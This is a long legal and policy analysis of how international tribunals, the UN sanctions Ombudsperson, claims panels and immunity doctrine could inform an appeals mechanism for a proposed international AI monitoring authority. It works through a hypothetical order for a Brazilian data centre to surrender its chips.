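The ILO tribunal has seven judges and no appeal level. By 2009 it was open to about 38,000 serving and former officials of some fifty organizations, according to the ILO. These organizations include the IAEA and the OPCW, so staff at two of the world's main weapons inspectorates can already take employment disputes to it.

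An official must first use her employer's internal appeal procedure, which varies by organization. She then has 90 days from the final decision to file a complaint. IW:LEARN's *ILO Administrative Tribunal* notes that filing does not suspend the decision. If the judges uphold her complaint, they can cancel the decision, or award compensation where cancelling it is impossible or inadvisable.

The staff union Union Syndicale objects in *ILO Tribunal* that the tribunal's judges have declined to hold oral hearings since 1989 and have no means of enforcing their judgments. An official whose employer will not pay can return to the tribunal and ask it to order compliance, but it is up to the organization's member governments to make it obey. An organization can also leave the tribunal, as the World Meteorological Organization did when it moved its staff disputes to the UN system.

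### How the judges review a discretionary decision

Managers need some freedom to decide whom to promote or whose contract to renew. The ILO tribunal therefore does not ask whether it would have made the same choice. It cancels a discretionary decision only if:

- the person or body that took it had no authority to do so;
- it broke a rule of form or procedure;
- it rested on an error of fact or law;
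- it overlooked an essential fact;
- it was an abuse of power; or
- it drew a plainly wrong conclusion from the evidence.

#### The post that nobody had authority to abolish

Ana Teresa Saez García worked in Rome for the Global Mechanism, a small body that helps countries find money to fight desertification. The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries, hosted the mechanism and issued her contracts. In December 2005 the mechanism's managing director told her that her post would be abolished because of a budget cut, and that her contract would end in March 2006.

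IFAD's internal appeals board recommended reinstating her, but its president refused in April 2008. She went to the ILO tribunal that July. In Judgment 2867, of February 2010, the tribunal accepted that an organization has wide discretion over renewing a contract, but found against IFAD on the first ground on the list. The member states of the desertification treaty approved the mechanism's programme and budget, and nothing they had decided authorized the managing director to abolish her post. IFAD's president had therefore made an error of law by upholding the decision. The tribunal ordered IFAD to pay her two years' salary, €10,000 for distress and €5,000 in costs.

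The judges only had to compare what the managing director had done with the documents that gave him his powers. They did not have to decide whether the mechanism could afford her, or whether she was good at her job. A court could make the same comparison for an official of an AI authority who had ordered a laboratory to stop its work.

#### The same test for an order to surrender chips

Nothing in the list depends on employment, so the test is the easiest part of the system to transfer to an AI monitoring authority. The table applies the test to the order that Brazil surrender the chips in the data centre.

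| Ground | Possible fault in the order |
|---|---|
| Lack of authority | The Director-General orders the surrender, although the treaty leaves that to the executive council |
| Breach of procedure | The council rules before Brazil's five days to provide clarification have run out |
| Error of fact | The inspectors attribute a neighbouring site's electricity use to this one |
| Error of law | The council applies the lower limit for retraining an existing model to a new one |
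| Overlooked fact | Nobody reads the logs that show weather forecasts |
| Abuse of power | Council members want the site closed to help a competitor |
| Plainly wrong conclusion | The council treats heavy use of the chips as proof of forbidden training, although forecasting would use them just as heavily |

The ILO test allows more review than the rule for mining companies, which forbids the Seabed Disputes Chamber to review how the seabed regulator uses its discretion. A judge applying the ILO test could check the council's reasoning for an obvious mistake, but the council would still decide how much risk is acceptable. A government that would never let judges make that decision might accept this much review.

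In practice, judges leave policy choices to the organization. In *2024-UNAT-1439-Corr.1, Egor Ovcharenko* (2024), the UN Appeals Tribunal considered workload standards for UN language staff who revise their own work to be a matter for management's discretion. A laboratory that challenged the limit on training runs as too low should expect judges to defer to the AI monitoring authority in the same way.

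The last grounds on the list require much more evidence than the first. A judge can quickly check who signed an order, but to find that the council overlooked a fact, she must know what information the council had, including any intelligence reports. Abuse of power is even harder to establish, because the person alleging it normally has to prove it, and officials seldom record an improper motive. An operator relying on these grounds would need access to the authority's file, or at least a judge who had read all of it.

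The list also leaves out whether a measure was too harsh. In disciplinary cases, both tribunals separately consider whether the penalty was out of proportion to the misconduct. An AI treaty would need to add a similar test for operators to be able to argue that a milder measure, such as sealing the chips, would have been enough.

### When only the employer could go to The Hague

Saez García's case continued at the ICJ after Judgment 2867. At the time, the ILO tribunal's statute let an organization's executive board challenge a judgment there for lack of jurisdiction or a fundamental fault in the tribunal's procedure. The board did this by requesting an advisory opinion, which the statute made binding. IFAD's board sent the court nine questions in April 2010, arguing among other things that Saez García had worked for the Global Mechanism and not for IFAD.

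On 1 February 2012, more than six years after Saez García had learned that her job would end, the court unanimously upheld the tribunal's judgment. It also criticized the review procedure, which let IFAD challenge a judgment it had lost but would not have let Saez García do the same. She also could not appear before the court. The judges reduced the imbalance by holding no oral hearing and having IFAD pass on her written arguments. They doubted that a system designed in 1946 met the modern principle that both sides should have equal access to a court, but they had no power to change it.

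The ILO's members abolished the procedure on 7 June 2016. The tribunal's judgments are now final for both sides, although it can still review them itself in exceptional cases.

The UN General Assembly had already ended a similar procedure in 1995. From 1955, a member state, the Secretary-General or the employee could ask a committee of governments to send a judgment of the old UN tribunal to the ICJ. The committee sent only three, and the court upheld the tribunal each time. The procedure formally treated staff more equally, since they could apply too, but governments decided which applications reached the court.

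The 2012 IFAD case still influences how lawyers think about disputes with international organizations. In May 2026 the drafting committee of the UN's International Law Commission adopted draft guidelines on settling such disputes. One guideline recommends taking account of the two sides' positions and any "possible disparity between them". Fife (2026) explains in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties* that the committee took the word "disparity" from Judge Christopher Greenwood's declaration in the case.

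### What the authority's own inspectors would gain

An AI authority could join either system soon after it was founded. To use the ILO tribunal, it would have to meet the tribunal's admission standards, declare that it accepted the tribunal's jurisdiction and get the approval of the ILO's Governing Body. To use the UN's Appeals Tribunal, it would need an agreement with the UN and its own neutral first-instance procedure. The International Seabed Authority has taken the second route. In October 2025 one of its employees won an appeal, and the judges sent his case back to the Seabed Authority's internal appeals board for a decision on the merits (UN Appeals Tribunal, *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal*, 2025).

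Access to a tribunal would indirectly protect states too. An inspector who refused to exaggerate her findings about Brazil would be safer if her superiors could not dismiss her without a hearing. But the tribunal's judgment would protect only her job or pay. A finding of breach against Brazil would stand even if her case revealed that the evidence for it was false.

Such pressure can reach the head of an inspectorate, as it did at the OPCW. In April 2002 its member states dismissed the Director-General, José Bustani, at the urging of the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. Bustani had been trying to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he believed that Washington wanted him out because inspections in Iraq would weaken its case for war. The OPCW argued that the ILO tribunal could not review a decision of the member states. The judges rejected that argument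 and held the dismissal unlawful in July 2003, after the United States had invaded Iraq and a successor had held Bustani's post for a year. They reasoned that governments able to remove an organization's head at will could put political pressure on its work. They awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of his term and €50,000 in moral damages.

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Director-General could tighten the limits on AI training in an emergency, so the United States and China would have similar reasons to want a compliant Director-General. A ruling like the one in Bustani's case would make a dismissal more expensive and embarrassing but would probably not reverse it in time.

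Many of the inspectors might have no access to the tribunal. The November 2025 version of the draft relies on inspectors who represent the United States and China, and those governments might employ them. The UN already excludes comparable people from its tribunals. In the letter drafted in 2025, the legal committee repeated that specialists whom governments lend to the UN free of charge may request a management evaluation but may not go to either tribunal. The same rule applies to interns and most volunteers.

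### Why outsiders cannot use the tribunals

Brazil, the data centre's operator and the nurses have no employment contracts with the authority. The ILO tribunal can hear complaints against other organizations only if they concern officials' terms of appointment or staff regulations, so it would reject complaints from all three without considering whether the order was lawful.

One clause of the tribunal's statute, Article II, paragraph 4, does not require the claimant to be an official. It lets the tribunal hear disputes over contracts that name it as the judge, but only contracts "to which the International Labour Organization is a party", according to the ILO. An AI authority that joined the tribunal therefore could not give operators access to it under this clause by naming the tribunal in its agreements to supply chips or approve training runs.

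The ILO's members could amend the clause to include other organizations. That would help a company whose licence set out its rights, but the judges would still be ruling on the contract. They could decide whether the authority had broken a promise to give 30 days' notice before suspending a training run, but not necessarily whether the council had been right to find Brazil in breach. The nurses would still have no contract to rely on. Employers, unions and governments at the ILO would also have little reason to let a labour court hear disputes about computer chips.

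Writing a new statute and borrowing the test would be simpler. The statute would have to give states, operators and affected people standing to challenge inspection orders, findings of breach and restrictions on research, and define a challengeable decision broadly. Between 2009 and 2023 the UN Dispute Tribunal rejected 1,303 applications without examining the merits, mostly because the employee had skipped the management evaluation or had no administrative decision to contest. A hospital that relies on an operator's chips could fail for the second reason, because the authority's order to switch them off would be addressed to the operator.

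Union Syndicale complains that staff often cannot challenge a general rule at the ILO tribunal until it harms them individually. Abdellaoui (2026) makes a similar criticism of the UN tribunal in *What Dispute Tribunal Reveals About the UN Internal Justice System*. An employee can usually wait until a rule reduces their pay and recover the money later. But a laboratory would have to start a training run before it could contest a rule that might stop it, and could lose the run even if it won the case. The statute should therefore let a company challenge a rule that plainly applies to its planned work.

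Outsiders would also need legal help. From 2009 to 2023 the UN Dispute Tribunal rejected as inadmissible 42% of cases from people who represented themselves, compared with 15% of those in which the UN's legal aid office represented the employee. The office turns away weak cases, which accounts for some of the difference. Two nurses could not hire the specialists that a cloud company could.

Governments might fear that companies would file many pointless claims if the tribunal were open to them. The UN tribunals ordered applicants to pay costs for abusing the procedure in only 16 cases over those fifteen years, which is somewhat reassuring. However, UN staff gain little from prolonging a case they will lose, while an operator training a forbidden model might gain months to continue. The new tribunal could remove that incentive by following the ILO rule that filing a complaint does not by itself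 suspend the decision being challenged.

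## Remedies for people who are sanctioned or harmed by an international body

International organizations give their staff a court partly because few people would work for them without one. Outsiders whom an organization punishes or governs have much less bargaining power. Since 1999 the UN has frozen the bank accounts of suspected terrorists, governed Kosovo and, through its peacekeepers, brought cholera to Haiti. An AI monitoring authority would resemble these operations more than a World Bank loan, because it too would use coercion. Of the people harmed, only the suspected terrorists obtained a procedure that regularly changes the outcome. They got it after European courts refused to enforce the sanctions without reasons and evidence.

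### Getting off a UN sanctions list

On 17 October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaida and the Taliban. Every UN member then had to freeze his assets. The committee consists of the same 15 governments as the Council and decides by consensus. It did not hear Kadi or show him any evidence. To get off the list, he needed a government to take up his case and all 15 members to agree.

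Kadi could not sue the UN, so he sued the EU, which had carried out the freeze in Europe through its own regulation. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review what the Security Council had decided. The European Court of Justice disagreed on 3 September 2008. It reviewed the EU regulation rather than the Council's resolution, and held that the regulation had to respect fundamental rights whatever its origin. Nobody had told Kadi why he was on the list, so he could not defend himself or ask a judge to check the reasons. The judges annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, but kept it in force for up to three months so that he could not move his money while the EU corrected its procedure.

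The European Commission obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again that November. He sued again and won in 2010. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment on 18 July 2013, holding that at least one of the reasons for a listing must have a sufficiently solid factual basis and that the EU has to prove it. If the evidence is secret, the EU may show it to the judges alone, who decide whether the secrecy is justified and how far they can rely on material that the listed person could not answer. In Kadi's case the EU had no evidence to show, because it had relied on the UN's summary.

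The judgments can weaken Security Council sanctions, which work because every country applies them. A suspect could move his money to wherever courts reviewed the sanctions most strictly. Uneven enforcement would be more dangerous under an AI treaty, since one exempt country could house the chips that all the others had made their operators surrender. However, the court left the EU free to freeze Kadi's assets if it gave a reason and some evidence, which a committee with a sound case should be able to supply.

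#### The Ombudsperson

In December 2009, 15 months after the first judgment, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the al-Qaida list. The committee could still refuse any request, because removal required consensus. The EU's General Court criticized this when it ruled for Kadi in 2010, and in June 2011 the Security Council reversed the rule. The sequence suggests that Kadi's case mattered a great deal, although other courts and several governments had also pressed for reform.

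A listed person can now write to the Ombudsperson without going through a government. The Ombudsperson has four months to collect information from the governments concerned and from the UN's own experts, and may take two more. In the two-month dialogue that follows, which the Ombudsperson may also extend by two months, the Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, in person if possible, and relays the answers to the committee. The Ombudsperson then writes a report that recommends keeping or removing the name.

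A recommendation to keep the name on the list ends the case, although the petitioner may apply again with new information. If the recommendation is to remove the name, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all 15 members agree to keep them. A member that cannot get that agreement may have the case referred to the Security Council, which has another 60 days to decide. The sanctions stay in force throughout the process, which takes about nine months without extensions.

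Before 2011, one government could keep a person on the list by withholding its consent. Since then, a government that disagrees with the Ombudsperson has had to persuade the 14 others or take the dispute to the full Council. In the office's first ten years, neither the committee nor the Council overruled a recommendation to remove a name. By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson had completed nearly 90 cases, and more than 60 had ended in removal. One was Kadi's, which ended in October 2012, nine months before he won his last case in Europe.

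The first Ombudsperson, the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost, asked whether the information provided a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, a much lower standard than proof of a crime. But she considered the petitioner's situation at the time of the request, so someone who had broken with al-Qaida could be removed from the list even if the committee had been right to add him.

Prost also negotiated arrangements for reading classified files, and more than a dozen governments have agreed to them. The petitioner does not see the files but should learn the substance of the accusation. The Ombudsperson cannot rely on evidence that a government refuses to share. An intelligence service that had photographed a hidden chip cluster might accept this procedure more readily than a court hearing, because only one vetted outsider would see the photograph. The accused operator would not see it,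 and would have to trust that outsider to notice if it showed a different building.

The Ombudsperson's position is weak. The UN has hired Ombudspersons as consultants on short contracts, and Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge, resigned in 2021 after complaining that this arrangement did not protect his independence. The post had been empty for nearly a year before he took it up in 2018. The office also covers only the list for al-Qaida and Islamic State. People on the UN's other lists apply to a contact point in the UN secretariat that cannot recommend their removal.

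Some of those people have turned to human rights courts. The UN had listed Khalaf Al-Dulimi as a financier of Saddam Hussein's intelligence services, and he lost his assets in Switzerland after the Swiss courts declined to examine the listing. In June 2016 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated his right to a court. The judges said the Swiss courts should at least have made sure that the listing was not arbitrary.

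An AI authority could apply the Ombudsperson's rule to its own orders. If an independent reviewer advised against making the Brazilian operator surrender its chips, the order would lapse unless the United States and China, the two members of the MIRI draft's council, both voted to keep it. Either government could therefore end the order by not voting for it, but two governments that had just approved it together might easily do so again. On the fifteen-member council of the earlier version, at least one government would be much more likely to have doubts.

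### Lead poisoning in Kosovo

The UN Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) governed the territory after the 1999 war. It made the laws, ran the police and was immune from the local courts. In June 1999 a mob destroyed the Roma quarter of Mitrovica and drove out its roughly 8,000 inhabitants. The UN housed several hundred of them in camps near the waste heaps of a lead smelter. In November 2000 a report for UNMIK warned of lead poisoning there, but some families remained in the camps for more than ten years. Lead damages young children's brains, usually permanently.

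In 2006 UNMIK created the Human Rights Advisory Panel, whose three foreign members could hear complaints from individuals. They could examine the facts and apply the main human rights treaties, a much broader standard than the Inspection Panel's, which is whether the World Bank followed its own policies. But their opinions did not bind UNMIK.

In 2008, 138 Roma, Ashkali and Egyptians (the last two are related minorities in Kosovo) complained to the Panel about the camps. While the case was pending, UNMIK changed the Panel's rules to bar complaints that the UN's internal claims procedure might resolve, so the Panel closed the case in March 2010. In July 2011, UN lawyers in New York rejected the families' claims on the grounds that they were about how UNMIK had carried out its mandate and were not private-law disputes. The families then had no other procedure left, so the Panel reopened the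 case in 2012.

In its opinion of 26 February 2016, the Panel found that UNMIK had violated the families' rights to life, health and family life, subjected them to inhuman and degrading treatment, and discriminated against them. It recommended that UNMIK publicly acknowledge its failure, apologize and take steps towards paying adequate compensation.

In 2017 the UN expressed "profound regret" and set up a voluntary trust fund for projects in the affected communities. Governments gave it almost nothing, and even if fully funded it would not have compensated the complainants individually. The UN paid the 138 complainants no compensation.

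The Panel had received 527 complaints by the time it closed in 2016, and UNMIK did not pay compensation for any of them. But the Panel's opinions created an official record of what had happened, which the families could use in their campaign. For the nurses at the Brazilian hospital, a similar panel could establish that the monitoring authority knew patients depended on the chips. It could not make the authority switch the chips back on or pay for the scans the patients had missed. UNMIK's rule change shows why an authority should not be able to change its reviewers' powers while they are hearing a case against it.

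### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in central Haiti in October 2010, downstream of a base for UN peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the base had entered a tributary of the country's longest river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made more than 800,000 ill. Genetic tests showed that the Haitian bacteria closely matched a strain then circulating in Nepal.

The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a standing claims commission, with one member chosen by the UN, one by Haiti and a chairman chosen by both. The UN has promised such commissions in many countries but has never set one up. It normally settles small claims, such as those from traffic accidents, through internal boards. Since 1998 the General Assembly has capped compensation for an injury or death at $50,000. Claimants normally have six months to apply and get nothing for pain and suffering.

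In November 2011 lawyers filed claims with the UN on behalf of 5,000 Haitians. They asked for $100,000 for each death, $50,000 for each survivor, clean water for the country and a public apology. The UN replied on 21 February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" because considering them would require a review of political and policy matters. It relied on section 29 of the 1946 immunities convention, which limits the UN's duty to settle disputes to private-law claims. The UN classified the claims as public, which put them outside that duty, and never decided whether it had been negligent.

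The distinction is hard to defend in this case. A claim that sewage leaked from a compound and poisoned the neighbours' water is a standard private-law claim almost anywhere. Cost may better explain why the UN refused to hear the claims. At the rates the lawyers requested, paying every victim would have cost about $41 billion, roughly five times the UN's yearly spending on peacekeeping at the time. An AI authority could incur losses on a similar scale by wrongly shutting down a large cloud provider. The UN could have limited its bill by capping compensation, but because it refused to hear the claims, even the strongest went unpaid.

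Victims sued the UN in New York in October 2013, arguing that it could not keep its immunity after breaking its promise to provide another remedy. A federal appeals court rejected that argument on 18 August 2016. It held that the UN's immunity under the convention does not depend on whether the UN fulfills its duty to provide for dispute settlement, which is set out in a separate section.

That December, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized to the Haitian people for not doing enough about the epidemic. He announced a $400 million plan for treatment, clean water and material support to victims. As in Kosovo, the plan relied on voluntary contributions, and the trust fund collected only a little over $20 million. The UN spent that money on health and community projects and made no payments to individual victims.

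If an AI authority's inspectors drove a lorry into a neighbour's wall during a raid, the authority would probably pay for the wall. But if the neighbour complained that the raid was unnecessary or that the authority had chosen a dangerous way of cutting the power, the authority could argue, as the UN has, that the complaint is a matter of policy.

### Does immunity depend on another remedy?

The European Court of Human Rights has given people a stronger argument against immunity than the Haitians had. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked for a British company on computer systems at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany. When their work ended, they claimed that German law had made them the agency's employees, but the German courts upheld the agency's immunity.

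The European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity in February 1999. But it said a "material factor" was that Waite and Kennedy had reasonable alternative means of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the agency's own appeals board or sued the companies that had hired them out. The two men lost, but later claimants could argue that immunity should fail where an organization offers no such alternative.

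An employee of the Western European Union, a defence organization that no longer exists, sued it in Belgium over her dismissal. The Brussels labour court of appeal refused the organization immunity after finding that its internal appeals commission was not independent enough, partly because member governments appointed the commission's members for only two years at a time. Belgium's highest court upheld the refusal in 2009. An AI monitoring authority might therefore be open to lawsuits in Belgium if its executive council could replace the members of its review panel every two years.

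The argument that immunity is unlawful without an alternative remedy failed in a case brought by survivors of the Srebrenica massacre. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing the town, which the UN had declared a safe area and Dutch peacekeepers were supposed to protect. An association of survivors sued the UN and the Netherlands in the Dutch courts, which upheld the UN's immunity. In June 2013 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the survivors' complaint about this. The judges acknowledged that the survivors had no alternative remedy against the UN, but held that this did not automatically make immunity unlawful. They were unwilling to let national courts judge military operations that the Security Council had authorized.

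This precedent would help an AI authority, particularly if the Security Council had endorsed the authority's orders. The case of the two computer workers was about employment, while a raid on a suspected data centre looks more like a security operation. A judge could distinguish the two situations by asking whether a lawsuit would obstruct the organization's central task. A claim for the hospital's losses, filed after the raid, would obstruct that task much less than an injunction to keep the inspectors out.

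The survivors did better against the Netherlands, which had no immunity in its own courts. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the state partly liable for the deaths of about 350 men whom the peacekeepers had sent out of their compound. It set liability at 10% because it thought the men would have had only a small chance of surviving if they had stayed. Neighbours of a Brazilian data centre could likewise sue Brazil over the conduct of Brazilian police. If American inspectors caused the damage, the neighbours might have to sue in the United States.

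#### Indian villagers and a power station

The United States narrowed immunity in a different way. In 2008 the IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Fishermen and farmers there complained that the plant had damaged their water, fish stocks and crops. The IFC's accountability mechanism found failings in how the IFC had assessed and supervised the project, but the villagers were dissatisfied with the response. In 2015 they sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based.

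A 1945 American law gives international organizations "the same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity at the time, but Congress has since allowed people to sue them over commercial activities connected with the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*, the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one on 27 February 2019 that the same limits apply to the immunity of international organizations.

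The villagers still lost. In 2020, a lower court held that their case was really about how a power station in India was built and run, so it was not based on commercial activity in the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022.

The ruling would help few people against an AI authority, because an inspection is not a commercial activity and the 1945 law does not reduce immunity that a treaty grants separately. Reinisch's *Third report on the settlement of disputes* (2025) notes that most organizations have immunity "from every form of legal process", whereas the founding treaties of development banks generally specify where people may sue the banks. The authority would probably get the broader immunity. A company that had leased it an office or sold it computers might use *Jam* if the treaty did not grant immunity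 from such claims, but an operator whose chips it had seized would have no commercial transaction to sue over.

### The International Law Commission's draft guidelines

These cases leave it unclear whether an organization must offer a remedy in return for its immunity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers that studies and helps develop international law, tried to connect the two in 2026. Its *Daily Bulletin* (2026) records that the Commission adopted 12 draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May and their commentaries on 23 July. Guidelines 7 to 12 cover disputes between organizations and private parties.

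Reinisch, who prepared the drafts, had proposed five guidelines on this subject. AALCO, an intergovernmental body that advises Asian and African states on law, reproduces his wording. The table compares his wording with the adopted version, as drafting committee chair Fife described it to the Commission.

| Subject | Proposed in 2025 | Adopted on 29 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Disputes with private parties | The same, with a definition of "private party" (7) |
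| Choice of procedure | Parties should settle disputes in good faith and a spirit of cooperation | The same, with regard for any disparity between the parties (8) |
| Immunity | Immunity from court proceedings "should be respected" | Immunity, including from enforcement, "is to be respected" (9) |
| Providing for settlement | No separate guideline | Organizations "shall make provision for appropriate modes" of settlement (10) |
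| Access to justice | Wider access to arbitration, courts or other reasonable alternatives | Wider access to courts or reasonable alternatives, which must be effective (11) |
| Minimum procedure | Independent and impartial adjudicators; due process | The same, for all procedures of an adjudicatory character (12) |

The definition of a private party, taken from the Commission's earlier work on the responsibility of organizations, covers any person or entity other than a state or an international organization. The operator, the hospital and each of its patients would qualify.

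Guideline 10 could make the greatest practical difference. Its wording resembles section 29 of the 1946 convention, but Fife explains that it is not limited to contracts and other private-law disputes. The drafters cited the ICAO's headquarters agreement with Canada as a recent example of this broader duty. An organization that followed the guideline could not turn away people like the Haitians merely by calling their claims public, and an AI authority could not leave the hospital without any procedure on the ground that switching off chips was a policy decision.

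However, guideline 10 only requires an organization to try to settle disputes. The committee rejected the words "shall settle" because it did not want to oblige organizations to resolve every dispute. It also left them a wide choice of formal and informal procedures, so an authority might start by offering the nurses only a meeting with its officials.

Guideline 11 sets a higher minimum. According to Fife, if negotiation or mediation fails, access to justice may require a third party and a procedure that eventually produces an effective outcome. Its phrase "reasonable alternative means" comes from the Waite and Kennedy judgment and from *M.L.D. v. Philippines*, a staff dispute in which the UN's Human Rights Committee applied the same idea. The guideline gives arbitration and administrative tribunals as examples, and the drafters thought an ombudsperson could also qualify. It also requires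 that the procedure "not amount to arbitrariness or denial of justice".

The UN's sanctions Ombudsperson would have a good chance of meeting this test, since a favourable recommendation usually ends the sanctions. The Kosovo panel would probably fail it, because complainants could prove a violation and still receive nothing. Neither body is clearly "adjudicatory" in the sense of guideline 12, which was written mainly for courts, arbitrators and administrative tribunals. The committee agreed that the commentary should also identify minimum safeguards for other procedures. Otherwise an organization could avoid the independence requirement by giving its reviewers only the power to advise.

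#### "Should" or "shall"

The drafters argued at length about how firmly to word each guideline. Some wanted "should" throughout, because guidelines are recommendations. Others replied that many treaties already require states to respect immunity, so "should" might make a binding rule look optional. The Commission had used "shall" in guideline 6, on arbitration and courts, because it thought that guideline restated existing law.

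On immunity, the committee compromised on "is to be respected", which Fife describes as more normative than "should". It kept "should" in guideline 8 because some members feared that "shall" would be too strict if people read "party" and "dispute" very broadly. In guideline 10 it used "shall" for the duty to provide a procedure, since the wording came from binding treaties. But those treaties mostly bind organizations only in private-law disputes, while the guideline covers all disputes. An AI authority could therefore argue that it must provide a procedure for disputes with its suppliers, but that guideline 10 only recommends one for people who object to its orders.

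The guidelines would not be binding even with a stronger verb. The Commission normally gives governments and organizations time to comment before it adopts a final text, and its members may still change the wording. The General Assembly's legal committee began debating the Commission's work on 26 October, according to the UN Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). In an earlier debate, Malaysia told the committee that immunity "must not be used to obstruct access to justice", but also called it crucial to an organization's work.

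#### Criticisms from the Commission's members

*Statement by Mr. Mario Oyarzábal on the Third Report* (2026) objects that the original proposals treated a villager's dispute with an organization much like a dispute between two governments, and argues that a free choice of procedure means little when one side is much stronger. An organization can sue a private party in a national court, but its immunity prevents the private party from suing it there. Arbitration may cost more than a worker or a village can afford. Mediators and claims boards are often part of the organization itself, which sometimes also appoints the board members.

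The drafters responded by adding the reference to disparity in guideline 8 and naming administrative tribunals in guideline 11. They did not adopt Oyarzábal's proposal to require accessibility in guideline 12, by which he meant that cost, language or distance should not stop people from using a right they formally have. The phrase "more widely accessible" in guideline 11 partly overlaps with his proposal, but it concerns whether a procedure is open to people at all. A person could have a right to arbitration against an AI authority and still be unable to pay the arbitrators.

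Other members pointed out that the organization may be the weaker side. According to the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3718th meeting* (2025), many organizations are short of money and may face a richer private opponent. The adopted wording allows for both situations. A large cloud company could spend more on one lawsuit than a new AI monitoring authority's yearly budget. A rule that always favoured the private party would help that company as much as the nurses.

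Some drafters wanted separate rules for different kinds of claim. Oyarzábal similarly argued that arbitration may suit a commercial contract but not a community that has suffered human rights violations. The committee kept a single rule requiring at least one reasonable alternative, without saying which kind of procedure each claim needs. This makes the guidelines easier to apply to new organizations, but an AI authority could offer arbitration to everyone and argue that it had complied, even if only the cloud companies could use it.

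Oyarzábal's boldest proposal was that future treaties and agreements with host countries should give an organization immunity from suit only if private parties have an appropriate remedy. He argued that this would protect organizations too, because judges would have less reason to set immunity aside. The committee did not include the condition. Fife stresses that guideline 11 does not oblige organizations to waive their immunity or submit to national courts. Reinisch also opposes weakening immunity and thinks organizations should balance it by offering better procedures of their own.

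Making an AI authority's immunity conditional on an adequate review body would give the executive council a strong reason to set one up before the first inspection. It would also encourage operators to claim, as inspectors arrived, that the review body was inadequate and that immunity had therefore lapsed. National judges would then have to rule within hours, which is the kind of interference that immunity is meant to prevent. Limiting the condition to compensation claims made after an inspection would avoid these urgent rulings. An operator that had wrongly lost its chips could still seek compensation in a national court if the authority had provided no other remedy.

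## Drafting a review clause for an AI monitoring authority

National judges would have little reason to question the immunity of an authority that had an adequate review body from the start. Proposals for AI treaties seldom describe such a body, so drafters will have to borrow most of the clause from other fields.

### What the AI proposals contain

Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* (2023) sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce bans. None of the seven is a court or an appeals board, although a few of the proposals include one. Gutierrez suggests an organization that would issue Interpol-style "red notices" about dangerous AI systems and have an arbitration board where developers and member states could contest them. Nemitz favours institutions like those of the law of the sea, including an international court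 to enforce the treaty. But a court that enforces a treaty against member states does not necessarily hear complaints against the organization itself.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development of a large model if its risks were unacceptable. Their review of other proposals has sections on auditing, verification and incentives but none on appeals.

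The fullest mechanism is in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The paper proposes a political council, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency, a joint laboratory and an Adjudicator. The Adjudicator would settle disputes between states and hear cases from countries whose own law is inadequate, for example because it does not make anyone liable for harm from AI. It would then report its findings to the council and recommend remedies or penalties.

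This would do little for Brazil if the agency wrongly accused a Brazilian data centre. The Adjudicator's listed functions do not include disputes between a state and the agency. The Adjudicator could only make recommendations to the council, which would also decide on enforcement and adopt some of the rules the Adjudicator applied. The hospital might gain more, since it could perhaps claim against a careless operator if Brazilian law gave it no remedy.

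A short guarantee of independent review in a framework convention would cover every later protocol. Drafters may be tempted to leave review until inspections are closer. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data centre inspections as a distant goal, because the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would leave most new institutions to later protocols so that governments can agree on a framework convention quickly. But governments might negotiate the inspection protocol in the weeks after an AI accident, when few of them would insist on a right of appeal.

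At China's invitation, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Magliveras 2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China 2026) describes the organization's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance, and mentions no power to inspect sites or punish breaches. If its members later gave it such powers, they would face the same choices as the drafters of a new treaty.

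### Whether to allow outside review at all

In 2005 the lawyers Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart described an emerging "global administrative law", meaning the rules and practices that make international bodies act openly, hear the people affected, give reasons and submit to review. These bodies increasingly do the work of national ministries, such as issuing licences and listing suspects, but often without the same controls.

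Scholars in this field argue that review improves decisions. An official who expects an outsider to read the file has a reason to check details such as the address and to keep good notes of interviews. The European Commission lost the French supermarket case largely because it had not recorded its interviews properly, which is an easy fault to correct.

Another argument for review is that it makes decisions easier to accept. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed residents of Chicago and found that people who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law, even if they had lost. A government probably would not feel the same about losing a technology it considered vital. But the authority would also need the support of governments outside the dispute, because they would have to stop selling chips to the offender. A ruling from someone outside the council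 would give them a better reason to do so.

Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* because they think a handful of companies or powerful states should not decide the technology's future. If the agency's council answered to nobody, a few powerful states could still decide it.

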